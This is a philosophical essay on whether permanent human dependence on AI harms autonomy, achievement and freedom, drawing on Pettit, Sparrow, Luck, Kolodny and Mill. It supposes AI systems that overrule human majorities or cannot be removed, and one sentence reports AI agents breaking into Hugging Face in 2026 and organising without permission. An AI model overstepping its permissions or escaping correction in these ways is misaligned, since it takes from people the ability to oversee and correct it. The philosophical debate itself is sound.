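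AI would threaten authorship far more directly if it made people's choices for them. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines an AI system that acts in humanity's best interests and decides what people eat, whom they date and what work they do. He compares it to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian for someone who can't manage their own affairs. Once the AI chooses better than people do, he argues, they must either decide for themselves and do worse, or let the AI decide. He thinks no benefit could compensate for the loss.

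Krook defends this last claim with the example of the "happy slave". Defenders of American slavery said that slaves were happy and so had no need of freedom. Krook answers by citing Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Douglass's testimony is credible, but it doesn't support Krook's claim. If the slaves were miserable, their misery is reason enough to condemn slavery, and the example cannot show whether losing autonomy is bad for someone who really is content.

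Krook's dilemma also applies less widely than he suggests. People already defer to doctors on questions that have an expert answer, such as which drug to take, without feeling that they have stopped running their lives. If someone is deciding whether to become a painter or a priest, which has no expert answer, an AI system might predict which life would go more smoothly, but she could reasonably care more about painting. In either case, she could depend on AI for all her food and medicine while making the decision herself.

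Price and Vold, two philosophers at Cambridge, describe a "destination problem" that arises even if engineers align AI with human values. They expect people to want machines that behave better than humans do, and such machines would probably discourage some behaviour that people now take for granted, such as favouring their own tribe. The result could be "a life in a well-curated moral zoo". They concede that losing the freedom to behave badly can be progress, as it was when people lost the freedom to keep slaves. So whether losing a freedom matters depends on what people were free to do. An AI system that prevented unwise marriages would take away some of people's control over their own lives, while one that prevented murders would take away almost none.

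### Three societies

The second premise of both arguments is doubtful because it requires that dependence always include a loss that it might only sometimes bring. We can test how much this difference matters by comparing three equally comfortable and safe societies.

In the self-reliant society, people grow the food and run the hospitals with machines they understand. They are as well off as people who have AI because they have rich soil and few diseases. In the active society, AI systems do this work and nobody could take it over. People there write operas, climb mountains, study mathematics, bring up their own children and argue about what the AI systems should aim at, and they often fail at what they try. The passive society has the same AI systems, but its people watch entertainment all day and accept whatever the AI suggests, including whom to marry.

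The active society is just as dependent on AI as the passive one, but few people would think it nearly as bad. This suggests that dependence is not the main thing wrong with the passive society. Most people would probably rank the active society close to the self-reliant one, and some would rank it higher, because writing operas is more interesting than writing invoices. Danaher would be among them, since he argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that work is bad for most people most of the time, in ways they don't always notice.

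Many people might give up a year of life to turn the passive society into the active one. Fewer would give up another year to make the active society self-reliant if they then had to get up early to do farm work.

But none of these societies is passive without being dependent, so comparing them doesn't completely separate dependence from passivity. Suppose a harmless drug kept everyone in the passive society fully trained in farming and medicine, and they had all the land and equipment they needed to live without AI. They would no longer be dependent, but if they still spent their days watching entertainments and marrying as the AI suggested, their lives would seem hardly any better. Ending the passivity, by contrast, removed most of what was wrong with the passive society.

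The test also doesn't show which aspect of passivity matters. An AI system could assign everyone hard, interesting projects without asking what they wanted, which would give them achievement without autonomy. It could also offer many kinds of easy amusement and let people choose freely among them. Neither society looks as good as the active one, so achievement and autonomy probably both count. But a committed hedonist won't share these judgements.

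A critic of dependence can reply that the active society wouldn't last. Danaher argues along these lines in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*. A moral agent takes responsibility for what she does, while a moral patient is someone to whom good or bad things can happen. Human beings are always both, but Danaher thinks a person's agency can weaken if she doesn't use it. He argues that anything that suppresses moral agency threatens some of the foundational values of our civilisation, and that current trends in robotics and AI will suppress it. This could happen even if the robots are neither malicious nor very clever, because people who can have whatever they want delivered may stop doing things.

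Danaher expects people to lose agency first at work, then in government and law, and finally in their private lives, as AI assistants take over their decisions and even supply the motivation to carry them out. Chan (2020), in *The rise of artificial intelligence and the crisis of moral passivity*, objects to the last step, arguing that Danaher has shown that people will be tempted to rely on assistants, but not that most will give in. Chan points out that many readers would refuse Nozick's experience machine because they want to live their own lives, and they might refuse such assistants for the same reason.

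This is less reassuring than it sounds, because people in Weijers's surveys were more willing to accept the machine if their friends and family already had, and AI assistants are likely to spread in the same way. Liu and colleagues also found some sign that instant answers make people less willing to struggle. But Chan is right that Danaher has to supply the evidence, and a study of people doing fractions for fifteen minutes provides little. Even if Danaher's prediction came true, the passivity would be an effect of dependence, and a society might prevent it, for example by building assistants that gave hints and left the decisions to their users.

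### Games and the loss of stakes

Bernard Suits imagined something like the active society in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a philosophical dialogue about games. People in his utopia can have anything they need without effort, so they spend their time playing. Suits defines playing a game, in brief, as volunteering to overcome obstacles that one could have avoided. His definition has three elements, which Hurka illustrates with golf. The player has a goal that she could describe without mentioning the game, which in golf is to get a ball into a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of doing it, such as walking up and dropping the ball in. She accepts the rules because they make the game possible.

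By this definition, a man who leaves his machine in the barn because he enjoys using a scythe may be playing a game, but a farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine is not. One of Suits's utopians could order houses by telepathy but builds them by carpentry because it takes more skill. He can earn as many points as a builder today on Hurka's scoring rule, which counts the steps in a plan regardless of the plan's purpose. Hurka thinks the utopian may even gain something a reluctant builder lacks, because if difficulty is good, then loving it for its own sake is a further good.

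John Tasioulas, who wrote the other half of the paper, thinks the main good in games is play rather than achievement. If he is right, Suits's utopians have even less reason to worry, because they could play badly and still have most of what makes a game worth playing.

The obvious complaint about this life is that nobody needs the houses. Danaher's blog, *Philosophical Disquisitions* (2018), calls games "ultimately inconsequential", since nothing of value depends on whether the player succeeds. Hurka accepts part of this complaint. He thinks we should admire a chess champion less than Nelson Mandela, even if their work was equally difficult, because Mandela's success was worth having apart from its difficulty. Bringing about a good result on purpose adds value to the achievement as well as to the world. People in Suits's utopia could go through all the steps of farming or medicine, but they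 would never have the good of feeding or curing anyone.

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, include the same factor in their account. They judge an achievement by the value of what it produces, how much the person contributed, how much effort or sacrifice it took, and whether the person acted voluntarily. They add that nobody earns more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. Taken strictly, this would count against the man with the scythe. But they also credit Lee Sedol, who won 18 world titles at the board game Go, with real excellence, although they regard his victories as neither good nor bad in themselves. The rules of Go make it difficult too, and without them there would be nothing to excel at. The scythe is perhaps less clear-cut, because it depends on whether the man is practising a craft or only trying to impress his neighbours.

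If Hurka is right, the active society lacks a real good, but it is hard to say how much that loss matters. Hurka allows that such a utopia might still be better overall than any world where people's work is needed. He compares this to Moore's point that compassion for real pain is good, yet the best possible world would contain no such compassion because nobody there would be in pain. We wouldn't hurt people so that others could comfort them, and by the same reasoning we shouldn't let patients die so that surgeons can feel needed.

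Most people in the self-reliant society don't have much of this good either. If one of its surgeons stays at home, a colleague operates. Patients in a well-run hospital need surgeons but seldom need a particular one, and the more safely a society organises its work, the less depends on any one worker. Even now, fairly few people do work that changes something that would not have happened without them. The office worker whom Danaher and Nyholm imagine stapling papers all day is probably not one of them.

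The loss of stakes also doesn't come from dependence, but from the work going on just as well without people. Suppose that surgeons could no longer operate without AI, but the AI also needed their hands. The surgeons would depend on it completely and would still save lives, so they would have the good that Hurka describes. In the capable society, by contrast, enough people could run the hospitals, but the AI runs them perfectly well. No human surgeon there saves anyone who would otherwise have died, so surgeons have lost that good even though they don't depend on AI.

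Human effort might become unnecessary for far more than surgery. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) calls a society "post-instrumental" if human effort serves no practical purpose in it. In a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) explains that people would have no practical reason even to run or study, because nanobots could exercise their bodies while they slept and AI could write new knowledge straight into their brains. Bostrom calls this deep redundancy. He thinks shallow redundancy, where machines have only taken over all the jobs, is a fairly superficial problem that a good culture of leisure could solve.

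Bostrom is optimistic even about deep redundancy. He thinks AI could give people tasks that would engage them fully, which he calls artificial purpose, and that they would have pleasures and experiences of beauty far beyond ours. He acknowledges that, on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, their lives would fail to meet a condition for meaning because people would no longer produce anything of value. But he asks why it would not be enough to love and appreciate what is good. Hammerton replies that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh great pleasures against a loss of meaning, so we can't tell whether the pleasures would make up for the loss.

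The tended society need not be deeply redundant. Its members depend on AI for vital functions, but a boy there may want his own father to teach him to swim and not accept a better teacher as a substitute. The daughter might also find that her father wants her company more than his dinner. Hurka (2019), in the *New Statesman*, names pleasure, understanding and love as human goods alongside achievement. In love, at least, people seldom see each other as replaceable.

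### Dependence as the normal human condition

Some philosophers would object that both arguments treat self-reliance as normal and dependence as a misfortune. Eva Feder Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities and has always needed care, argues in *Love's Labor* (1999) that theorists of justice have imagined society as an association of independent adults. They leave out everyone who is too young, ill, old or disabled to be independent, and the people who look after them. Everybody has been completely dependent on someone, and most will be again. Kittay denies that permanent dependence makes a life a poor one, and describes her daughter's life as full of affection and joy.

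Alasdair MacIntyre argues in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) that dependence makes independence of mind possible. People learn to reason for themselves only because others first look after them for years, often making sacrifices without keeping count. He thinks people need virtues for receiving help as well as for giving it, including the honesty to admit how much they have received.

Adults in good health depend on others almost as thoroughly. Hardly anyone who drives a car could make its tyres or refine its petrol, and no one understands every part of a modern computer. An engineer who designs processors relies on a baker for bread, and the baker relies on engineers like her for the processor in the till. Neither seems to have a worse life as a result. If dependence by itself took away achievement or authorship, nearly everyone alive would already have lost both.

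Ed Roberts would have died without machines and assistants, but he directed his own life to a degree that few people manage. Polio left him almost completely paralysed as a teenager, and he slept in an iron lung. He studied at Berkeley, helped to start the independent living movement among disabled people, and later ran California's department of rehabilitation. People in the movement used "independence" to mean controlling the help one receives rather than doing without it.

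His example also shows why disability is a poor model of passivity. Danaher mentions childhood, illness and severe disability as conditions in which people are more like moral patients than agents, though he adds that not every illness or disability undermines agency. Needing help with everything is different from deciding nothing, and Danaher fears only that robots will lead to the second.

These arguments refute the claim that dependence always makes a life go badly, but they don't show that dependence on AI would be just like dependence on people. Kittay and MacIntyre both describe care among people, who take turns giving and receiving it. A child grows up and looks after someone else, usually not the person who looked after her. An adult who relies on a baker also does things that others rely on. In the tended society, people might still take turns giving comfort and company, but they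 would always receive food and medicine and never provide them.

### What humanity does as a whole

Each person today depends on other people, but humanity as a whole doesn't depend on any other agent. It depends on plants for food, but plants don't make decisions. If AI systems became agents and people permanently depended on them, humanity would depend on another agent for the first time. This would be true even in the active society, where individual lives go very well.

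People have fed themselves and wiped out smallpox by their own joint efforts. If such collective achievements are good in themselves, one could argue that permanent dependence would end something good, even if individuals went on writing operas. A remark quoted by Danaher and Nyholm suggests that people do care about achievements on this scale. When the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, the philosopher Carissa Véliz wrote that it "did not feel like a win for humanity" in the way that conquering a disease or landing on the moon had.

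If people no longer kept the species going themselves, it isn't obvious who would be worse off. Bradford's explanation of why achievement is good appeals to the exercise of the will, and humanity has no will of its own, so the explanation applies only to the people who take part. With some eight billion people alive, the average person's share in that work is tiny. Anyone who thinks the loss is larger than the sum of those shares has to say that a world can be worse without being worse for anyone in it. Some philosophers accept this about the loss of a species or a great painting. But anyone who takes that view here gives up the claim that dependence makes people's lives go worse, which is most of what made the arguments from achievement and autonomy persuasive.

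The achievements of AI systems would not count as human achievements just because people built the systems. Parents can be proud of a daughter who becomes a surgeon, but they can't claim her operations as their own. Danaher and Nyholm say much the same about AlphaGo, whose designers created the program but were not responsible for its particular moves. If AI systems had designed their own successors for three centuries, the link to any human would be weaker still. The founders' achievement would stand, but their descendants would have no more part in it than tourists have in the building of a medieval cathedral.

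Even if collective achievement is good in itself, a society can lose it without becoming dependent. AI also does the work in the capable society, so humanity no longer feeds itself there either and keeps only the ability to start again. When the capable and tended societies were compared, an ability that nobody would ever need seemed to matter little, and the same seems true for one person. Two men of forty might live contentedly with their parents, one able to move out tomorrow though he never will, the other unable to cope alone. We would normally feel sorry for the second man because his parents will die one day. If they were going to live for ever and go on loving him, he would have little reason to envy the first man, except that they could still put him out of the house.

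## Domination by an AI that never misuses its power

A man who can't cope alone lives in his parents' house only as long as they allow it, even if they would never dream of turning him out. Republican philosophers think this makes him unfree. They would say the same of people whose food comes from a kind AI system that could stop supplying it. (These philosophers take their name from the Roman republic and have nothing to do with the American party.)

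### Living by permission

A Roman slave depended on the will of a master, or *dominus*. A slave with a lenient master might do as he liked for years, but he was still a slave because the master could stop him at any moment. Philip Pettit, a leading figure in the revival of republican thought, concludes that people can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them. He defines interfering with a choice as removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do so. An agent dominates someone if it has the power to interfere at will, whether or not it does.

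Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, describes an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets him say what he likes at election time. Pettit thinks the worker then has latitude but not liberty, because he speaks only with her permission. Interference can also occur without domination. *Digital Domination* (2025) gives the example of a Metro passenger who unknowingly takes a stranger's favourite seat before she boards, which upsets her plans but does her no injustice.

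Almost anyone can interfere with almost anyone else in some small way. Pettit therefore finds domination clearly objectionable only when it reaches the basic liberties, the choices people need for a flourishing life in their society, such as where to live and whom to associate with. He thinks people have enough protection if they pass the "eyeball test", which means they can look one another in the eye without the other's power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference. Whoever controlled the tended society's food supply could penalize any choice, so that power would reach the basic liberties.

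Pettit objects to dependence on another's will, not on circumstances, so republican freedom doesn't require self-sufficiency. He avoids the word "independence" because it suggests freedom from both kinds of dependence. His theory therefore gives a clear reason to treat dependence on AI differently from dependence on plants, if AI has a will.

### Sparrow and the well-kept pet

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said that once computers had control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it and might, with luck, become their pets. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak has welcomed the idea. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that the pets of kind owners are still pets, so people should not want this future even if the AI is certain to be kind.

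Sparrow compares a friendly AI that interferes in people's lives only for their own good to a benevolent dictator, who is still a dictator. He argues that power is compatible with freedom only if those subject to it can resist it. A government has to justify its decisions in terms that citizens accept, and it must lose its power if they remain unconvinced. The ultimate check is that citizens can overthrow it. But people who write about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, generally assume that nobody could overthrow one. If they are right, a friendly superintelligence would refrain from harming people only because it didn't want to.

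Sparrow derives this power from the AI's superior intelligence rather than from dependence. A superintelligence could dominate even people who had kept all their farms and hospitals, because it could take those from them. In the tended society, dependence could give AI systems the same power even if they were no cleverer than good surgeons and farmers, because anyone who overthrew them would starve.

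According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), central bank independence is acceptable partly because legislators can change the bank's mandate and occasionally do. The usual republican remedy for a dominating institution is to replace its officials or limit its mandate. That remedy does little if an AI has power because it is more capable than people or, as with the tended society's off switch, because doing without it would harm them.

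The capable society's unused land and equipment could therefore matter even if the AI is certain never to fail, because people who can feed themselves can refuse an order from whoever feeds them now. On the republican view of freedom, that is a gain even if no order ever comes, but only if the AI could not seize the land.

Sparrow also applies the eyeball test. People could not meet a superintelligence as equals, and they would have a strong incentive to pander to it, much as dogs and cats work to please the people who feed them. They might fear that it would stop treating them well, and worrying about how it would react would make it harder for them to plan.

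Sparrow thinks that guaranteeing an AI will never turn against people is not enough to preserve their freedom, because it still could if it wanted to. Its design would have to make it incapable of wanting to. He doubts that an AI with such hardwired limits would count as an agent, and so as "genuinely" intelligent. He also doubts that anyone could impose these limits on a superintelligence, and warns that fixed motives might leave the AI serving a mistaken idea of people's interests. He concludes that concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

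### Luck and the wish for God to exist

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, reconstructs Sparrow's argument in numbered steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should want nothing to dominate us.
3. If we should want nothing to dominate us, we should not want there to be a friendly superintelligence.
4. So we should not want there to be one.

Two further claims support the third step:

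5. If we should want nothing to dominate us, we should want nothing to exist that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
6. A friendly superintelligence could do so.

"Arbitrarily" here means without the control of the person affected, so even well-judged and generous interference can be arbitrary.

Luck then puts God in place of the superintelligence. His God need only be at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the AI, and might never intervene in the world. Sparrow's reasons all seem to apply to God too. God would mean well and know what was good for people, but so would a wise and benevolent dictator. God might consult people before sending a flood, but they could not remove God from power if they disliked the decision. Nobody could look God in the eye as an equal. As for hardwiring, a perfectly good being cannot want anything immoral, but believers don't usually conclude that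 God is not an agent. Luck adds that he hopes his readers are unable to form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents.

If Sparrow is right, people should hope that God does not exist. Anyone who wants God to exist, believer or not, has to reject one of the steps. Luck rejects the first and defends this by describing two futures.

In both futures, humanity builds a friendly superintelligence and uses it to invent technologies that transform human life. Despite the AI's efforts, people grow decadent and fearful, and decide to protect their luxury by attacking any alien civilisation that has superintelligence or soon will. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or subjugates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can do so when appropriate, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better,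 even though its AI dominates humanity.

Luck concludes that we should want to be optimally free rather than maximally free. An optimally free person has as much freedom as is possible while there is a dominator that would interfere only when it was right to. Such a dominator would have to count lost freedom as a reason not to interfere, so it would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette but not from scolding the child slightly too harshly. Luck finds some support in the work of the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should keep some dominating power over their children because removing it would deprive the children of adequate care and intimacy, which matter more than freedom from domination.

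### Where the comparison with God breaks down

The comparison between God and a friendly AI works well for the features Sparrow mostly relies on, which are overwhelming power and the lack of any way to remove whoever holds it. It works less well for goodness, because Luck's main model is a God who is perfectly good by nature, whereas an AI's friendliness depends on whether its designers succeeded. Pettit can accept that this difference matters even though he thinks domination doesn't depend on how likely interference is, because being unable to want to do wrong is different from being unlikely to do it.

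Whether such a being dominates anyone depends on the definition of arbitrary power. Sparrow quotes Pettit's 1997 definition, on which interference is arbitrary if the agent can choose it at its pleasure, without reference to the interests or opinions of those affected. A perfectly good God could not disregard people's interests in that way. Luck quotes a 2012 definition, on which the interference need only be "uncontrolled by the person on the receiving end". Nobody controls God, so on this definition God dominates everyone. A believer who prefers the 1997 definition can accept Sparrow's argument about an AI that might change its mind and still be glad that God exists.

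Building AI is also a human choice, unlike the existence of God. Someone can be content to live under a master who was always there and still think it wrong to create one, especially one that future generations could never escape. Gheaus's example of parents is also a poor guide to permanent dependence, because children grow up. An atheist who hopes there is no God because God would be a master can accept the conclusion that Luck expects to be unwelcome.

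The two futures are not enough to prove Luck's conclusion. Pettit's basic liberties are choices that everyone can exercise at the same time, and the freedom to wipe out other civilisations is not among them. Someone could welcome an AI with the power to prevent a massacre and still object to one with power over whom people marry. Perhaps no superintelligence could have the first power without the second. Even then, the objection to the second would remain, and preventing a massacre would be a reason to accept that power despite the objection.

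A future can also be better overall and still contain something bad in itself, just as a patient can be right to have a leg amputated even though losing it is bad. Luck isn't entirely consistent about this. He writes at one point that people should object only when someone dominates them wrongly, which suggests that they lose nothing when the domination is rightful. But he ends by hoping that he would not begrudge a well-motivated AI its existence, despite the freedom people would lose. If there is a loss, he and Sparrow agree that domination by a friendly AI is bad in one respect, and disagree about how much it should count.

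### Fear, flattery and status

Most of the harms Sparrow describes are effects of domination, so they make it instrumentally bad. Fear, pandering and abandoned plans make people's lives worse, but they would disappear if people trusted the AI completely or never thought about its power. Three centuries of good treatment might lead to either. Nobody would have much reason to flatter an AI that treated everyone equally well whatever they said to it.

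Sparrow's complaint about status doesn't depend on such effects. However relaxed people became, they would still be able to live as they wished only because the AI let them. Pettit thinks someone who learns years later that another person had power over him can rightly conclude that he wasn't fully free, even though he noticed nothing at the time. If freedom is good in itself, then domination is constitutively bad, because it includes a lack of freedom.

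Pettit values freedom from domination both for what it brings and in itself. He has called it a gateway good, which brings other goods with it, and according to Luck, he thinks it is necessary for justice and democracy. In *Domination and Subordination* he also calls subjection to another's power "objectionable in itself". He distinguishes the worry that someone will interfere, which grows as interference becomes more likely, from the worry that someone has the power to interfere, which remains however unlikely interference is. Only the second worry applies to an AI that is certain never to misuse its power.

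Pettit's examples give limited support to the second worry. In one, taken from Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, Nora is legally in the power of her husband, Torvald. Pettit thinks Nora would need a change in the law even if Torvald were entirely well-meaning and regretted having this power. She surely would, but real husbands change their minds, fall ill and go bankrupt. A reader who sides with Nora may have these dangers in mind, just as many people who refuse the experience machine worry that it will break down.

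The eyeball test has the same problem. People pass it if they have no *good reason* for fear or deference, and it is hard to see what reason anyone has to fear an agent that will certainly never hurt them. If the members of the tended society know that their AI is such an agent, they seem to pass. Pettit could answer that the AI's power is itself a reason for deference, but then the test would add nothing to the claim that power is objectionable even when harmless.

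Care theorists have made a more general objection. A nurse who would never hurt a patient still has the power to infect a wound instead of cleaning it, but it seems wrong to say that this power makes her a dominator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Kittay holds that unequal power between a carer and a dependant becomes domination only through abuse. By her standard, the AI of the tended society dominates nobody. A republican can reply that the nurse's power is acceptable because she faces prison if she harms a patient. But Pettit accepts that where there are no laws, even loving parents dominate their children. People who find that absurd will probably also reject his verdict on a kind AI.

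### Kolodny's criticism

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks Pettit has combined two largely unrelated complaints. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), a reply to critics of his book *The Pecking Order* (2023), Kolodny calls the concern with domination an "unstable amalgam". One part is the wish to be safe from other people's encroachments, and the other is an objection to social hierarchy, to being set beneath another person. Slaves had both complaints, so we can't use slavery to determine whether there is a third complaint about power as such.

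When the two complaints are separated, there is very little wrong with a faultless AI. People are safe from it because it will never encroach on anyone. They are also not its inferiors, if Kolodny is right that only natural individuals can be one another's superiors or inferiors. He thinks it is a kind of category mistake to rank a person below a collective body such as a state, and the same might be true of ranking a person below an AI system. But he was not writing about AI. A single system that talks to people every day and wins every argument might be easier to see as a superior than a government department is.

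Kolodny also objects that Pettit's theory makes domination inescapable. If you are dominated whenever some will *could* encroach on you, and a group of people can have a will, then your neighbours already dominate you, because they could band together and drive you out. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, illustrates the dispute with a gentle giant who is strong enough to do what he likes to a village. He doesn't want to use that power, so he goes to live on a nearby hill. Republicans generally say that he still dominates the villagers, while Kolodny sees no relation of inferiority. The AI in the tended society is in much the same position, except that people there would starve if it withdrew.

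Pettit answers that an existing agent dominates people if it can interfere with them, but the mere possibility that such an agent will come to exist is not domination. Neighbours who have never organised are not an agent, and they don't know what they could do together. This is a good answer about neighbours, but it also confirms that Pettit would count the AI as a dominator, since it already exists and controls the food.

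The answer suggests one way to reduce domination without ending dependence. If there were several separate AI systems and each could replace any of the others, no single system could coerce people by itself, and the mere possibility of the systems combining would not be domination. Frank Lovett, who has written on this with Pettit, makes an exception for a "latent team", whose members have already worked out how to act together or are about to. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 organised themselves without permission, so separate AI systems may offer less protection than separate neighbours.

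Icardi defends republicans with Dorothea Gädeke's narrower idea of domination. A mugger who catches someone alone has only opportunistic power, because anyone who came along would stop him. For Gädeke, domination requires power that the structure of society supports, such as a man's power over a woman under sexist norms. Kolodny replies that this turns her theory into one about hierarchy. Either way, the theory doesn't clearly settle whether the AI dominates people. The AI's power in the tended society has all the structural support it could have, but we aren't told that anyone there regards people as the AI's inferiors.

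### Dependence on things and dependence on persons

In *Emile* (1762), his book on education, Jean-Jacques Rousseau distinguished between dependence on things, which comes from nature, and dependence on people, which comes from society. He thought dependence on things does not harm freedom, while dependence on people corrupts both masters and slaves. He observed that a child who is told there is none left of something will accept it unless the child suspects a lie, because it is another person's ill will that the child resents.

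Republican theorists agree that weather and disease dominate people only as a figure of speech. If AI is a thing in Rousseau's sense, the members of the tended society depend on it as farmers depend on rain. They would have no master, though a failure of the AI would be a terrible misfortune.

Pettit defines an agent as a system that reliably pursues a goal across varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. It need not be conscious, and an AI that ran a country's hospitals would easily qualify as an agent rather than a mere thing. But domination requires more than agency. A dominator must know that it has the power to interfere, and whether it interferes must depend on its will. An AI that allocated operations by a fixed rule it could not depart from would be an agent by this definition, but it would have no discretion over whether to interfere.

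Sparrow's doubt about hardwired AI therefore helps his opponents. He suggests that an AI unable to want to harm people might not be an agent. If so, it could not dominate them, since on the standard republican view only agents can. Luck's example of the reader who can't want to torture a child suggests that such an AI might still be an agent, but even then it might not dominate anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit allows that domination can end when something external puts interference "cognitively off the menu". He thinks an internal restraint is enough only if it disables a person in the way a deep-seated neurosis does. A real inability to want to interfere would apparently meet that standard, though kindness alone doesn't. It would be very hard to show that an AI had such an inability rather than a strong disinclination, since either would explain why it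 had never interfered.

Rousseau might have welcomed an AI that was hardwired to apply the law and could not make exceptions. He wrote that if human laws could be as inflexible as the laws of nature, so that no human force could overcome them, dependence on people would become dependence on things again. Such an AI would come close to making laws that inflexible, but somebody would still have to write them and decide who could amend them.

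### The people behind the machine

Dependence on a thing can put people in the power of its owner. Someone who can close a dam whenever she likes has power over every farmer downstream, though the dam itself is not their master. If the AI systems of the tended society are mere tools, whoever gives them instructions can cut off anybody's food. The more reliably the systems obey, the more complete that power is, because no soldier or clerk is left who might refuse. Similarly, Pettit notes that people who have lost their resources through nature or new technology are easy to draw into contracts under which others dominate them.

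Some writers say that software can dominate people. In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas uses Pettit's theory to argue that certain seemingly innocent AI systems dominate the citizens of digital societies, whose basic liberties increasingly depend on them. The encyclopedia's possible example of domination without a human dominator is a warehouse where algorithms set the workload and cut the hours of workers who fall behind. The workers typically cannot contest the decision. But a firm chose the software and could switch it off, so it seems more accurate to say that the firm uses an algorithm to dominate its workers.

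Kolodny has little objection to the machine, but he can agree about the owners. He remarks that the state, without its robes and badges, is "other people". Owners are other people too, so they can be someone's superiors. He thinks an inequality of power is less objectionable if it is brief, limited in scope or easy to escape. An owner's power over people who permanently depend on AI for their food would be none of these.

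After three centuries there might be no owner left. Suppose the founders had fixed the AI's motives so that it could not want to interfere with anyone, and had then destroyed every means of changing those motives. People would depend on the AI completely and permanently without anyone dominating them, so permanent dependence need not involve domination. But if the founders had made a mistake about what people would need, nobody could correct it. If they had left someone able to correct the AI, that person could also have turned it against everyone else.

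## Self-government and the comparison with benevolent rulers

The founders could have let everybody correct the AI by voting on what it should aim at. That would make it harder for any one person to turn it against the rest. But if the AI would govern better without the votes, it isn't obvious what people would gain from them. Philosophers have long disagreed about what people lose when somebody else governs them well, though they had kings and colonial governors in mind.

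### Mill's good despot

John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), argues against the common saying that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if we could be sure of a good monarch. He first points out that such a monarch would have to follow the work of every branch of government in every district, with no more hours in his day than a labourer has. Otherwise he would have to pick out many honest and able officials, and a few people fit to supervise them. Mill grants for the sake of argument that a king could manage this. It is much easier to suppose that an AI system could, since it can read every hospital's records at once, although the records won't include everything the patients care about.

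Mill's main complaint is that such a king would rule a "mentally passive people". Few of us think hard about something if our thoughts can have no effect. Under a good despot there would still be scientists and trained officials, but everyone else would know public affairs only as people know a craft whose tools they have never handled. They would also stop caring about their country, because they would have nothing to do for it. Mill thinks that in a civilised country a good despot does more harm than a bad one because he makes the people more passive, and he blames the mild rule of Augustus for the Romans' failure to rebel against Tiberius.

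The Roman example is a warning about danger, since the Romans needed their old spirit only because a worse emperor, Tiberius, followed. No worse ruler would follow a reliably aligned AI. But Mill also calls the improvement of the people the principal element of good government, so he would think a government had failed if it left its people stunted, even if it did everything else well. This objection still applies to a reliably aligned AI if an active life is good in itself and people need politics to have one. The second condition is doubtful, because members of the active society write operas and bring up children without any prospect of running a ministry, and Mill himself allows that the business of private life exercises some intelligence, though within a narrow range.

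Mill also argues that good despotism would not last. A passive nation declines until a stronger one conquers it. If the despot educates his subjects properly, they will want to govern themselves, as the French philosophers of the eighteenth century did although Jesuits had taught them. If he allows a free press and elected councils, a majority will sooner or later oppose him. If he gives way, he becomes a constitutional king whom nobody can remove. If he doesn't, he must crush the opposition or enter a long conflict with his people, which Mill expects him to lose.

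These predictions fit AI badly. An AI system could keep invaders out, and it would probably win a conflict with people who would starve without it. But when a majority opposed it, it would still have to either yield or overrule them, and a "reliably aligned" AI might do either. An AI aligned with what people want would yield, and they would then be governing themselves through it. One aligned with what is good for them would sometimes refuse, which would make it a despot in Mill's sense, however good its reasons.

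Mill adds that even under a despot who let people do nearly everything they liked, they would know that they held their liberty "on sufferance". This is the republican objection to living by permission, and it would still apply if the despot governed better.

### Is democracy good in itself?

Mill defends self-government largely by what it does for people. The American philosopher Richard Arneson goes further, holding that democracy is valuable only for its results. He argues that a vote is a share of power over other people, because the laws it helps to pass bind everyone. In his view, nobody has a basic right to such power, any more than a surgeon has a basic right to cut people open. People may have it only if giving it to them protects everyone's rights and interests better than the alternatives would. Democracy may well do this better than any other form of government tried so far, but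 if an AI system did it better still, Arneson's argument would support rule by the AI.

Arneson's view can take account of Mill's argument. If voting makes people more thoughtful, that result counts in democracy's favour. But it would have to be weighed against the lives that better government would save, and a society could perhaps get the same benefit in other ways, such as through debating clubs.

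Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that democracy is also just in itself. People disagree about what is fair, make mistakes, and tend to think that whatever suits people like themselves is fair. So when a ruler's judgement overrides everyone else's, his subjects have reason to suspect that he isn't taking their interests as seriously as his own. Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, reports Christiano's principle that justice has to be visible as well as real. An equal vote makes it visible by publicly showing each person that her judgement counts as much as anyone's.

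This argument works only if the suspicion is reasonable, and an AI might give less cause for it than any king, since it might have no interests of its own and no family to favour. Three centuries of fair courts would also be good evidence that it took everyone's interests equally seriously. But people who can't follow the AI's reasoning can't see how it weighs a new hospital in one province against a new railway in another. Even a perfectly just AI might therefore fail Christiano's test, because nobody could tell that it was just.

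In *Rule Over None II*, Kolodny (2014) also gives equality the most weight, but he means equality of rank. He denies that democracy is valuable because it gives people what they want, because it realises a kind of self-government, or because civic activity is good for them. In his later book, Kolodny (2023) bases the case for democracy on each person's claim not to stand below anyone else. Anyone with more say over the laws than others is their superior in an important way, and equal influence prevents this.

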